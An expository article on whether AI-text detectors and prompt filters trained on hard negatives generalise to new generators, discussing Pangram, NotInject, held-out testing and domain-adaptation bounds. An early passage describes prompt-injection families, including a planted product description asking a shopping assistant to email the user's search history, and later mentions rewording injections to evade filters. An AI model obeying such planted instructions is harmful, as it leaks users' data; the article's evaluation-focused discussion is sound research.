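# Testing whether classifiers trained on hard negatives generalise to new generators

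## Hard negatives, generators and the usual way of testing

A hard negative is a harmless example that a classifier mistakes for the thing it is supposed to catch. People who build classifiers collect such examples and give them extra weight in training, because a classifier learns little from cases it already gets right. The practice began in computer vision and has since spread to detectors that estimate whether a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) wrote a text, and to filters that screen the prompts people send to LLMs. The material these classifiers must judge keeps changing, since companies release new models every few months and attackers keep inventing new prompts. This raises the question of whether training on hard negatives prepares a classifier for material from a source that was not in its training data, and what kind of test could show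 that it does.

Detectors of AI-written text already affect people's careers. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) reports that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, ran a commercial detector called Pangram on every submission to one of its tracks in 2026 and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. An author whose own prose triggers the detector has to contest the result. When the detector misses a machine-written paper, the error burdens reviewers who take the text for the author's work.

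Prompt filters similarly screen the input to an LLM. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) sorts what they should stop into four families: requests for harmful content, "jailbreaks" that use role-play or other framing to get round a model's safety training, "prompt injections" that insert instructions to take control of the model, and attempts to extract hidden system information. An injection can be inside data that the model fetches. In one example, a shopping assistant looks up a laptop, and the product description contains a request to email the user's search history to a stranger. Filters should let through harmless prompts, such as a question about the difference between hardwood and softwood.

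### Scores, thresholds and errors

In both cases a positive is an example the classifier should flag (an AI-written text, a malicious prompt) and a negative is one it should let through. The classifier gives each input a score, and it flags the input if the score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen. It can then go wrong in two ways, by flagging a negative or by missing a positive. Nakajima and Mizuno sent Pangram 5,000 abstracts that scientists had published before ChatGPT existed, along with versions of 400 abstracts that various LLMs had rewritten. These are the counts for the human texts and for two of the LLMs, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Muse-Glimmer:

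| Text | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written abstracts | 1 | 4,999 | 5,000 |
| Rewrites by GPT-5 | 374 | 26 | 400 |
| Rewrites by Muse-Glimmer | 81 | 319 | 400 |

The false-positive rate is the share of negatives that the classifier wrongly flags, here 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. Recall is the share of positives that it flags, which is 93.5% for GPT-5 and about 20% for Muse-Glimmer. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, differs much less between the two because the human texts far outnumber the rewrites. It is 99.5% on the human texts plus the GPT-5 rewrites and 94% on the human texts plus the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

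Even a low false-positive rate matters when most of the text being checked is human. Suppose a university checks 9,900 human essays and 100 AI-written ones with a detector that catches every AI essay and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones. The university will accuse 99 innocent students along with the 100 guilty. Many evaluators therefore fix the false-positive rate in advance, often at 1%, set the threshold to match, and report recall. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, add that without a fixed rate, a detector can look better at catching AI text because its maker lowered the threshold and let it flag more human writing.

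Another common measure, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A classifier can have a high AUROC and still catch few AI texts at a low false positive rate. If 5% of human texts are hard negatives that score above every AI text, and the other 95% score below every AI text, the AUROC is 0.95, but a threshold strict enough to hold the false positive rate to 1% catches no AI text.

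### What a dataset is made of

The generator, the model or system that produces examples (such as GPT-5), is only one part of what defines a dataset. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) label each training set by its prompting strategy, its LLM, and the source dataset that supplies the human texts and the topics. Six strategies, seven LLMs and four source datasets give 168 combinations, and they train a separate detector on each.

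The full generation process also includes sampling settings, labelling and clean-up. During clean-up, Xia and colleagues remove openings such as "Certainly!", bullet points and stray asterisks, any of which would give an AI text away. Nakajima and Mizuno also had to correct for changes to the human texts. Publishers' and indexers' software had turned curved quotation marks in the human abstracts into straight ones, while the LLM rewrites kept their curved ones. To make the typography match, they had to alter 46.2% of the rewrites and 17.1% of the human abstracts. Otherwise, a detector could have scored well by using punctuation. Such a feature, which predicts the label in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut.

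Researchers usually split one such collection at random, train the classifier on the larger part and measure its performance on the rest, the held-out data. In cross-validation, they repeat this several times so that every example is used for testing. Careful splits keep related items together. Nakajima and Mizuno, for example, put each human abstract and all its rewrites on the same side of the split, so that no detector is tested on a paper it was trained on. The held-out texts are then new to the classifier, but they were produced with the same generators, prompts, sources and clean-up as the training texts.

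### Mining and construction

Builders either mine hard negatives, by running the current classifier over a large pool of negatives and keeping the ones it flags, or construct them, by writing harmless examples that resemble positives.

Hard negative mining comes from object detection, where a program scans an image window by window for an object such as a face, and nearly every window shows only background. In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) put the imbalance at up to 100,000 background examples per object and trace the standard remedy to Sung and Poggio's face detectors of the mid-1990s. Sung and Poggio trained a detector on all the faces and a small random set of backgrounds, ran it, added its false alarms to the training set and trained again.

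Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2010), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models*, adapted the loop for support vector machines, classifiers that try to leave a margin of empty space between the two classes. Their algorithm keeps a small working set, drops easy examples from it and adds hard ones, meaning those that fall on the wrong side or inside the margin. They proved that it ends with exactly the classifier that training on the whole collection would have produced, but this doesn't guarantee how well the classifier will do on photographs from elsewhere. There was no such proof for other kinds of model, and practitioners usually ran the loop once. Even one run was awkward with deep networks, because training had to stop while the network searched the pool. Shrivastava and colleagues avoided this pause by mining inside each small training batch. The network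 scores thousands of regions from two images and learns only from those on which it currently does worst.

Researchers in text search took up the idea next. A search model learns to place a query near relevant passages and away from irrelevant ones, called negatives, which can be chosen in several ways. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports results on a standard benchmark where 1 is a perfect score. A model trained on random negatives scored 0.261, compared with 0.299 for negatives that share words with the query and 0.330 when the model mines its own negatives during training. Pangram's makers applied mining to detection. They searched a pool of about 28 million human documents for false positives and paired each one they found with a synthetic mirror, an AI-written text on the same topic and of similar length.

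Constructing hard negatives is more common for prompt filters, whose typical mistake is easy to describe. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found that filters had learned to react to single words. One widely used filter flagged the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" because attacks so often tell a model to ignore its instructions. Li and Liu listed suspicious words by comparing word frequencies in attacks and ordinary prompts, then had an LLM and three people with security expertise prune the list in turn. They then asked an LLM to write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words. All the open-source filters they tried classified fewer than 60% of the 339 prompts in the resulting test set, NotInject, correctly.

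Li and Liu also constructed hard negatives for training, using a method that borrows from mining. They ran each token (a word or a piece of one) in their model's vocabulary through the trained filter separately, noted which ones it classified as attacks, and generated 1,000 harmless prompts using those tokens.

Training a classifier on hard negatives can greatly reduce its false positives on other hard negatives made the same way. Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, cut a filter's false-positive rate on NotInject from 65.2% to 0.6% by adding NotInject examples to the training data. Because the training and test examples were made the same way, that figure doesn't measure how the filter treats harmless prompts from another source. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) addresses this gap by also testing on security-related prompts from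 public collections, which were not written around a list of trigger words, and reports false alarms there too.

Training a classifier reduces its loss, a number that measures how wrong it is on each example. A builder can give hard negatives more influence by multiplying their loss or by repeating them in the training set. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, define their method as multiplying the loss but implement it by repetition. They train a model, collect everything it got wrong, and train a second model on data in which each of those mistakes appears several times. The two approaches are equivalent on average, though *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (2020) shows that repetition can be more stable. The weights can also change during training. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, by Lin, Goyal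 and colleagues (2017), an example to which the model already gives a 90% chance of the right label counts for a hundredth of its ordinary loss.

### When the negative is really a positive

Mining hard negatives selects documents where the classifier disagrees with the label, and sometimes the classifier is right. Unless the pool is correctly labelled, the share of mislabelled documents among those mined grows as the detector improves. Suppose a pool of a million documents labelled as human contains a thousand that are AI-written. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will flag 950 of the AI texts and 9,990 human ones, so about 9% of the mined "hard negatives" are mislabelled. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, the detector flags the same 950 AI texts but only 999 human ones, and nearly half of the mined examples are mislabelled.

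Search researchers ran into this early because nobody can label every relevant passage in a large collection. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate by the developers of a system called RocketQA that 70% of the top-ranked unlabelled passages were relevant. *ARHN* (2026) explains that repeatedly using such passages as negatives pushes the model away from content it should find. *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) points out that the extra weight in *Just Train Twice* makes matters worse by amplifying annotation errors along with real mistakes. RocketQA's developers used a slower, more accurate model to re-score the mined passages and discarded the doubtful ones. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, instead used LLMs to find the mislabelled passages and relabel them as positives, and two search models improved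 by 0.7 to 1.4 points on a standard benchmark.

The 70% figure comes from search and should not be applied to AI-text detection, where a cut-off date is an easy way to keep AI text out of the human examples. Emi and Spero take human text only from 2021 or earlier, before AI writing was widespread, but this means their human examples get older every year. A cut-off date doesn't work for prompt filters, because a prompt's label depends on what it asks for, which a person or system has to judge.

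### What changes after training

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on. The generator can be new, as when Meta releases Muse-Glimmer and students start using it. The prompt can also change, and the same LLM writes differently when a user gives it three human examples to imitate or asks it to criticise and revise its own draft. The subject matter can change even if the generator and prompt stay the same, as when a detector trained on scientific abstracts is used on product reviews. These shifts tend to occur together in use, but Xia and colleagues vary one at a time so that they can tell which one caused a failure.

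Human writing also changes over time. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) trained an existing method for estimating the amount of AI text in a collection on scientific abstracts from 2010 and applied it to abstracts from 2020. It estimated that LLMs had written 15.1% of the sentences, though the true share was close to zero. The change in human writing produces false positives, the error that hard negatives are meant to fix, and mining old text for hard negatives cannot find phrasing that only came into use later.

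Deliberate evasion differs from all of these because the evader reacts to the classifier. A user can keep editing a text until the detector passes it, and commercial "humanizers" sell this as a service. An attacker can similarly reword an injection until the filter lets it through.

Researchers disagree about what evidence would show that a classifier can cope with such changes. Emi and Spero hold that training on broad data and mined hard examples produces a detector that generalises, including to subject matter and generators absent from its training. Fomin holds that only tests on sources left out of training entirely can show generalisation, because a classifier tested on familiar datasets can succeed by recognising the dataset. Ren and colleagues argue that test results for any fixed classifier go out of date, because its maker "moves first" and the models, writers and evaders change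 afterwards.

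## What held-out accuracy can and cannot show

Emi and Spero, Fomin, and Ren and colleagues would all expect a good classifier to do well on held-out data, but they disagree about how much that result shows. Statistics and logic can settle part of the disagreement without an experiment. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting a dataset into training and test parts as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. The split measures only the classifier's error on data from the process that produced the dataset.

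### An estimate for one process

In this section, P is the process that generated a dataset, and Q is any other process, such as one that uses a newer LLM. A classifier's true error rate on P is the share of examples it would get wrong in an endless supply from P. Nobody can observe that rate directly, so builders estimate it by counting mistakes on held-out examples. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, state that the classifier must be independent of the held-out examples for this count to be trusted. If nobody used those examples to train or choose the classifier, the estimate has an ordinary margin of error, which shrinks as the held-out set grows.

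The arithmetic is simplest when the classifier makes no mistakes at all. If its true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no mistakes in n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This chance drops to 5% when pn is about 3. A builder who sees no mistakes in n examples can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 3/n. Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because no patient has yet come to harm, and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley titled *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

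Emi and Spero trained a version of Pangram on emails from the energy company Enron and found no errors on 1,000 emails they had held out. The rule of three puts the error rate below 0.3%. They also held out about 4 million human documents to measure false positives. Zero errors on a set that large would put the upper limit on the false positive rate below one in a million.

Both limits apply only to P. The 1,000 emails came from the same company and years as the training emails. Testing on more Enron emails would not show how Pangram treats an email that a nurse writes in 2026, which comes from a different process. When Emi and Spero left all email out of training, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails, well above the 0.3% limit. The rule also assumes that the examples are independent. More than half of Pangram's pool consists of reviews, which Emi and Spero describe as often very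 similar, so 4 million documents carry less information than 4 million independent ones would.

### Many classifiers fit the same data

Even a perfect score on P doesn't show how well a classifier will do on Q. Ren and colleagues prove this with a short construction. Suppose a classifier correctly separates human text from all AI text, and a new LLM sometimes writes in a way that neither humans nor older LLMs ever do. Suppose also that a second classifier is identical to the first, except that it labels this new kind of writing "human". The two classifiers agree on all human text and all text by older LLMs, so both score 100% on P, however large the held-out set, but the second mislabels the new kind of writing. The same construction works for new human writing if the labels are swapped.

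The proof shows that if the builder's family of possible classifiers is flexible enough, it includes a bad one with a perfect score, but not that training will produce it. Training might favour rules that carry over to new LLMs, and Emi and Spero argue that hard negative mining has this effect.

Experiments on other tasks give reason for doubt. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) describes work by McCoy and colleagues, who repeatedly trained the language model BERT on a standard language task, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. The resulting models did about equally well on held-out data, but their results on data from elsewhere varied widely. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) reports the same pattern when researchers vary the training settings of image classifiers.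 It also finds that the way a model arranges familiar images internally predicts its results on unfamiliar ones better than its accuracy does, so held-out data may contain information about Q that accuracy leaves out.

Detectors of AI text are also less accurate on new generators. *Threat Scenarios and Best Practices for Neural Fake News Detection* (Pagnoni, Garciarena and Tsvetkov, 2022) reports accuracy above 90% on generators the detector was trained on, but 64.8% in the worst case, when an adversary trains a new generator.

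### An example with two features

An invented example shows how a classifier can do well on P and badly on Q, and how hard negatives can leave the problem in place. Suppose a text can have two features. The marker M is a quirk of one LLM, generator A, such as an unusual way of punctuating lists. The trace T is a pattern that all LLMs tend to leave in their prose. Generator B is a newer LLM that mostly lacks A's quirk. The two features occur independently of each other, at these rates:

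| Feature | Human texts | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| T | 5% | 90% | 90% |

Before generator B exists, a builder trains and tests a classifier on equal numbers of human texts and texts by generator A. Flagging every text that contains M misclassifies 1% of the human texts and 1% of A's, so its held-out accuracy is 99%. Flagging on T misclassifies 5% of the human texts and 10% of A's, so its accuracy is 92.5%. A builder who goes by held-out accuracy will choose M. When B comes out, flagging on M catches 10% of B's texts, while flagging on T would have caught 90%.

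Now suppose the builder mines hard negatives. The false positives of the M rule are the 1% of human texts that contain M. The builder gives each of them 20 times its normal weight, then rescales the human texts so that human and AI texts still count equally. Human texts with M now make up about 17% of the human weight instead of 1%, which raises the M rule's weighted error to 8.9%. The T rule's error stays at 7.5%, because T is equally common in human texts with and without M. The best rule is now to flag a text only if it has both M and T, with a weighted error of 5.9%.

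| Rule: flag if the text has | Held-out accuracy | Weighted error | False positives | Recall on A | Recall on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 99% | 8.9% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| T | 92.5% | 7.5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| M and T | 94.5% | 5.9% | 0.05% | 89.1% | 9% |
| M or T | 97% | 10.5% | 5.95% | 99.9% | 91% |

Held-out false positives fall from 1% to 0.05%, and this improvement would hold on new human texts from the same source. But recall on B falls from 10% to 9%. The classifier learned from the hard negatives that M alone is not enough reason to flag a text. It could not learn from them to flag texts without M, because that requires AI texts without M, and only 1% of A's texts lack M.

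The result holds for any weight between about 12 and 450, not just 20, because requiring both features is the best rule throughout that range. Above 450, ordinary human texts count for so little that flagging on T alone becomes the best rule. Recall on B then rises to 90%, but held-out accuracy falls from 94.5% to 92.5% and held-out false positives rise from 0.05% to 5%, so a builder who used either held-out figure to choose the weight would keep it below 450.

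### What a guarantee would require

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what a builder would need to know to turn a result on P into a guarantee for Q. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from existing users' email and must then work for a new user. For every classifier in a given family, they prove that:

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

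The divergence, d(P, Q), measures how differently the family's classifiers behave on the two processes. Any two classifiers in the family disagree with each other at some rate on P and at some rate on Q. The largest difference between those two rates, over all possible pairs, is ½ d(P, Q). The joint error, λ, is the lowest sum of error on P and error on Q that any single classifier in the family achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both, and training on P alone cannot be expected to produce a good classifier for Q.

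The builder can use held-out data from P to estimate the error on P, but not the divergence or the joint error. Estimating the divergence requires examples from Q, but not labels. Ben-David and colleagues suggest training another classifier to tell examples from P and Q apart. The more easily it can do so, the larger the divergence. Estimating the joint error usually requires at least some labelled examples from Q, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out. For an unreleased LLM, the builder has no examples, labelled or unlabelled.

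The example with M and T shows how weak the guarantee can be even when all three terms are known. Let Q contain equal numbers of human texts and texts by B, and let the family contain every rule that uses M and T. M appears in 50% of texts in P and 5.5% of texts in Q, so ½ d(P, Q) is 44.5%. The best joint rule flags any text with M or T. It is wrong on 3% of P and 7.5% of Q, so λ is 10.5%.

For the M rule, the bound is 1% + 44.5% + 10.5% = 56%, and the actual error on Q is 45.5%. A bound of 56% is useless, since tossing a coin gives an error of 50%. For the T rule, the bound is 62.5%, though the actual error on Q is only 7.5%. The bound ranks the two rules in the wrong order because the divergence and the joint error are the same for every classifier in the family, so the two bounds differ only in the error on P.

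A bound describes the worst case, so classifiers that do better on P may still usually do better on Q. *TS-OOD* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Miller and colleagues that found a strong correlation between the two accuracies across many vision models, but cautions that the study used limited visual changes or artificial noise. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* finds that held-out accuracy is the best predictor of results on noisy or pixelated images, though it sometimes fails. *BOOM* (2025), which tests models that predict the properties of molecules, finds that models with low scores on familiar kinds of molecule also score low on unfamiliar ones, but that a high score on familiar kinds does not guarantee a high score on the others. A correlation measured on altered images is weak evidence about how classifiers will do on text from a new LLM, so a builder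 who wants to rely on such a correlation has to measure it on AI text from several generators.

### Reusing the held-out set

The estimate for P can be wrong because builders look at held-out results repeatedly and act on them. A training run saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and a builder may keep the one with the best held-out score. A mining loop may add hard negatives until the held-out score stops improving. Dwork and colleagues list both picking the best of many classifiers and checking a stopping condition among the ways a classifier comes to depend on the held-out data.

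Picking the checkpoint with the best held-out score selects partly for luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true error rate of 1%, and their mistakes are unrelated. On 10,000 held-out examples, the measured error rates will typically scatter by about 0.1 percentage points, and the lowest will be about 0.81%. That figure understates the checkpoint's true error rate, even on new examples from the same distribution as the held-out set. On 4 million examples, the lowest would be about 0.99%, so a very large held-out set nearly removes the problem.

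*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) studies this kind of luck in image classifiers that differ only in their random seed. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, but some seeds gave more than 95%, which means over 10% fewer errors. The lucky seeds had not produced better models, since the models that scored higher did no better on other examples. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), which summarises the result, gives a correlation of only 3.1% between scores on one set of test data and another.

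Reusing a held-out set can do more harm when each new model depends on earlier results. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for how much held-out data a builder needs. Suppose the builder wants every measured error rate to be within one percentage point of the truth, with 95% confidence. Testing one model takes about 18,000 examples, and testing 100 models fixed in advance takes about 41,000. If the builder designs each model after seeing the previous result, the formula behind the 41,000 no longer applies. Using a new held-out set for each model would be safe but would take about 4.1 million examples in total.

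Reusing a test set seems to do less damage in practice than the theory allows. Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, shows entrants their scores on one test set throughout a competition and decides the final ranking on another that it uses only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared rankings on the two test sets in over a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) states that such comparisons frequently reveal significant overfitting, but the meta-analysis deserves more weight because it was systematic. One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a hundred of them gives far fewer than a hundred separate chances to be lucky.

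Testing on mined hard negatives can make a retrained classifier look better than it is. A classifier's false-positive rate on the hard negatives mined with it is 100% by definition, so almost any other classifier will do better on them. Suppose a builder retrains a detector with a new random seed and no new data. The old and new versions each flag 1% of human documents, but they share only half of their mistakes. On held-out documents mined with the old version, the false-positive rate falls from 100% to 50%, although the new version is no better. To avoid this, the builder should measure false positives on all the held-out negatives, or a random sample of them. Emi and Spero kept their 4 million held-out documents out of mining and measured false positives across each type of text. They evaluated the model on the same documents after every round, and their loop stops when a new model is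 no better than the last. This can make the measured false-positive rate too low, but with so many documents the effect is probably tiny.

The usual remedy is to make choices on one held-out set and report results on another. For example, when Emi and Spero studied how much training data Pangram needed, they chose checkpoints using validation data and measured accuracy on test data.

Dwork and colleagues designed a method called Thresholdout for builders who cannot collect new data for each test. A program keeps the held-out set hidden and compares each classifier's accuracy on it with its accuracy on the training data. If the two differ by less than a set margin, such as one percentage point, the program returns the training figure. Otherwise it returns the held-out figure with random noise added, and it stops answering after a fixed number of these noisy answers. The builder learns so little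 about the held-out examples that overfitting to them is provably unlikely, even after a very large number of tests. With mined data, the builder would need to replace the training figure with one from an ordinary sample of P, because hard negatives make the training set harder than P and the program would otherwise soon reach its limit. The proof assumes that the held-out examples come from the process the builder wants to know about, so Thresholdout protects the estimate for P but gives none for Q.

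### What held-out tests are good for

A held-out test can quickly show that a classifier has failed. If a prompt filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts from the same source as its training data, the builder has a problem to fix before collecting prompts from anywhere else. The results in *BOOM* support this use of the test, since models that did badly on familiar molecules also did badly on unfamiliar ones.

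Held-out data also reveals memorisation. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, explains that the standard statistical guarantees do not hold when a builder evaluates a model on its own training data, and describes the common practice of stopping training when error on a held-out set begins to rise. This check matters for hard negatives because a model that trains repeatedly on a small set of difficult documents could memorise them. Emi and Spero take Pangram's held-out results as a sign that it learned something general from the hard negatives instead of memorising them, and that conclusion is sound for new documents from the same pool.

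Builders can also use a fixed held-out set to check whether a new version has become worse at something. In the example with M and T, adding weight to the hard negatives lowers recall on A's held-out texts from 99% to 89.1%. The builder can measure this drop without any texts by B.

Breaking held-out results down by feature can reveal more than overall accuracy does. Among 10,000 held-out texts by A, about 100 lack M. The rule that requires both M and T catches none of them, while the rule that uses T alone catches about 90. That comparison would show the classifier's dependence on M before B exists, but the builder would have to suspect M first, because those 100 texts barely affect overall accuracy.

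## The case that mining hard negatives yields a general classifier

A builder who does not suspect the marker M could still find it by searching a large collection of human writing for false positives. Emi and Spero's case relies on this kind of search. They argue that a detector trained on random texts soon stops improving, because most texts are easy to classify, and that the texts it misclassifies can improve it further. They add each misclassified text to the training data together with its synthetic mirror, so the detector has to distinguish the two by the writing itself. They expect a detector trained this way to work on subjects and LLMs that were not in its training data.

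### Why random data stops helping

Emi and Spero first trained several detectors on random samples of increasing size. The samples contained human texts and their synthetic mirrors from ten domains, such as reviews, news and student essays. Accuracy levelled off at about 40,000 examples per domain and stayed below 98% even with 100,000 per domain, a million in all.

They explain this by how a neural network learns. The network trains on small batches of data and adjusts itself after each one by an amount that depends on its error, or loss. Many human reviews resemble each other, and the LLMs of the time were recognisable by overused words such as "delve". Once the network has picked up these patterns, most batches produce almost no loss, so it learns almost nothing from them. *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3* (Emi, Spero and Masrour, 2025) reports the same pattern in a later model, with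 several batches of nearly zero loss followed by a single batch with a very high loss. According to Pangram's website, the initial data did not carry enough signal to take the detector from 99% accuracy to 99.999%.

This explains why mining makes training more efficient, but not why what a classifier learns from hard cases should carry over to other kinds of text. Emi and Spero rely on the mirrors to explain that.

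### How mirrors work

Unless prompts control for topic, length and level of sophistication, LLM texts will differ from human ones in these respects, and a detector could learn those differences instead of how to recognise AI prose. Emi and Spero therefore base each prompt on a particular human text. To mirror a restaurant review, they ask for a review of the same business with the same star rating and about the same number of words. To mirror a student essay, they ask the LLM to suggest a title for it and then write an essay with that title. They sometimes include the opening sentences of the human text and ask the LLM to continue, which brings its style closer to the original and makes the pair harder to tell apart. They also tune the prompts by hand for each domain to keep out giveaways such as a stated word count.

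An experiment in *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) supports the claim that Pangram responds to the writing rather than the content. Seventeen computer science students and academics wrote 50 stories from outlines of LLM-written stories, without seeing the LLM's text. Pangram 4 flagged all 50 of the LLM's stories but only 8% of the human versions. It also flagged 92.4% of the documents that LLMs wrote from full outlines of human-written ones.

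Mirrors may not be the reason, however. Rajendhran and colleagues also trained their own detector, ProseLens, without mirrors, on ordinary web documents that an earlier version of Pangram had labelled as human or AI. It flagged none of the human versions and 86.5% of the documents that LLMs had written from human outlines. ProseLens may have learned the distinction from Pangram's labels, so the comparison does not show how much the mirrors contribute.

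### The mining loop

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Collect about 28 million human documents. Set aside 4 million for testing, and keep all email out of training to test the detector on unfamiliar subject matter.
2. Draw a random sample from the nine remaining domains, with mirrors, at 40,000 examples per domain (360,000 in all). Train a first model until it stops improving.
3. Run the model over the pool and collect the human documents it wrongly flags.
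4. Pick up to 10,000 of these false positives from each domain, or 80,000 in total. Skip student writing, because the pool has only 23,000 essays.
5. Generate a mirror for each one, add both texts to the training set and train a new model.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop when a new model is no better than the last.

The first round of mining brings the training set to at most 520,000 examples. The model that could not reach 98% accuracy was trained on a random sample about twice that size, so if the mined model does better, more data isn't the reason.

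The mining loop needs a very large pool of human-written text. The first model wrongly flagged 1.81% of reviews, so 15 million reviews would supply roughly 270,000 false positives, far more than the loop can use. It wrongly flagged 0.55% of news articles, so 500,000 articles would supply fewer than 3,000. By the end, the rate on reviews had fallen to 0.02%, and the same 15 million reviews would supply about 3,000.

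Emi and Spero choose false positives at random instead of taking the ones with the highest scores. This probably means they select fewer mislabelled texts, because an AI text included in the human pool by mistake would tend to score very high.

In the earlier example with M and T, giving hard negatives 20 times their normal weight did not help the detector catch texts by the new generator B. That example had only one generator in training, while Pangram's makers use many. Suppose the builder adds a second LLM, C, with M in 10% of its texts and T in 90%, and splits the AI texts evenly between A and C. Flagging on M alone is now only about 77% accurate. The most accurate rule is to flag a text with either feature, which catches 91% of the texts by the unseen generator B. This improvement comes entirely from adding the second generator, since no mining has been done yet. A good result for a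 detector that uses both mining and a variety of generators therefore does not show which one produced it.

### What the 2024 tests measured

Emi and Spero's best-known result is a fall in false positives from 2.29% to 0.02% on the documents they had set aside. These are some of the rates behind it:

| Domain | Before mining | After mining |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Wikipedia | 5.34% | 0.05% |
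| News | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| Student writing (not mined) | 0.75% | 0.04% |
| Email (not in training) | 6.60% | 0.00% |
| Average of all ten domains | 2.29% | 0.02% |

The 2.29% average counts every domain equally, so email, which had the highest starting rate, contributes more than a quarter of it. The figures for the other domains are based on documents from the same pool as the training data, so they are strong evidence only for new human-written documents of the same kinds.

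The table covers only human-written documents, so it cannot show whether mining made the detector better or worse at catching AI text. A detector that never flagged anything would score 0.00% in every row. Emi and Spero's detector does flag AI text, since it was 99% accurate on a separate benchmark of 1,976 documents they built from ten domains and eight LLMs. But they give no figure for the unmined model on that benchmark.

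The email row tests new subject matter. Emi and Spero conclude that hard negatives from other domains taught the detector something that also applied to email. However, they give two different false positive rates. The table lists 0.00%, while their text gives the 0.8% mentioned earlier for the entire Enron collection. On the 16,000 emails in their pool, a rate of 0.8% would mean about 130 false positives, so the two figures cannot describe the same model at the same threshold on the same emails. Even 0.8% is an eightfold improvement on 6.60%, and this improvement is the best evidence in the report that mining helps beyond the mined domains. The detector also missed about 2% of AI versions of the emails.

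Student writing might be a second example. In the table, its false-positive rate fell from 0.75% to 0.04%, although Emi and Spero mined no student essays. But they write that performance on student writing did not change, and conclude that the domain needs more data. The table and the text are again inconsistent, so this row is weak evidence.

Emi and Spero tested Pangram on 1,300 texts from each of seven open-source LLMs that were absent from its training. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, recall ranged from 99.61% to 100%, so Pangram missed at most about five texts per LLM. This is good evidence that it could detect text from LLMs it had not trained on. But four of the seven (Vicuna, MythoMax, OpenChat and SOLAR) are descendants of Llama 2 or Mistral, families that Pangram's main benchmark already covered. Emi and Spero also don't describe any change in how they prompted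 the LLMs, so the test probably varied little besides the generator.

A later result avoids the first problem. When Meta released Llama 4, Emi reported on Pangram's website that the company's detector had correctly classified 7,334 of 7,339 texts from the model's two versions. He credited the datasets, the mining, and the "broad prompting and sampling strategies" that had exposed the detector to many kinds of AI writing. Pangram again generated the test texts itself, using its usual kinds of prompt.

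The tests on the seven LLMs and Llama 4 show that the whole recipe worked on those generators. Neither test compares recall on a new LLM before and after mining, so they don't show that mining was responsible.

### The RAID episode

In January 2025, Emi and colleagues reported on entering their detector, Pangram, in a shared task, a competition in which several teams run their detectors on the same data. The data came from RAID, a public benchmark that includes text by older and weaker LLMs, such as GPT-2 and MPT. It also includes text by base models, which have learned to continue a text but have not been further trained to follow instructions. The only LLM text they had trained Pangram on came from modern, instruction-following models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

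Emi and colleagues' initial detector had "excellent precision but poor recall" on RAID. When it flagged a text it was nearly always right, but it missed many AI texts. They attributed the misses to unfamiliar generators. They don't give the recall figure, so the share of AI texts it missed is unknown.

It is also unclear whether this detector went through the mining loop. The paper describes initial training on a random sample with mirrors and doesn't mention a round of hard negatives, but it also says the method was otherwise the same as for the commercial product. Mining human text would probably not have helped much anyway, because it finds human documents that look like AI text, and the problem on RAID was AI text that looked human. The mirrors in each round would have come from the same modern LLMs as before.

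To fix this, the team reversed the loop. They ran the detector on the AI texts in RAID's training split, which competitors were free to use, and picked the 50,000 it got most wrong. They added these hard positives to the training data, each with its matching human text, and retrained. The new detector came first on texts by GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama, second on all LLMs together, and joint first on texts altered to evade detection.

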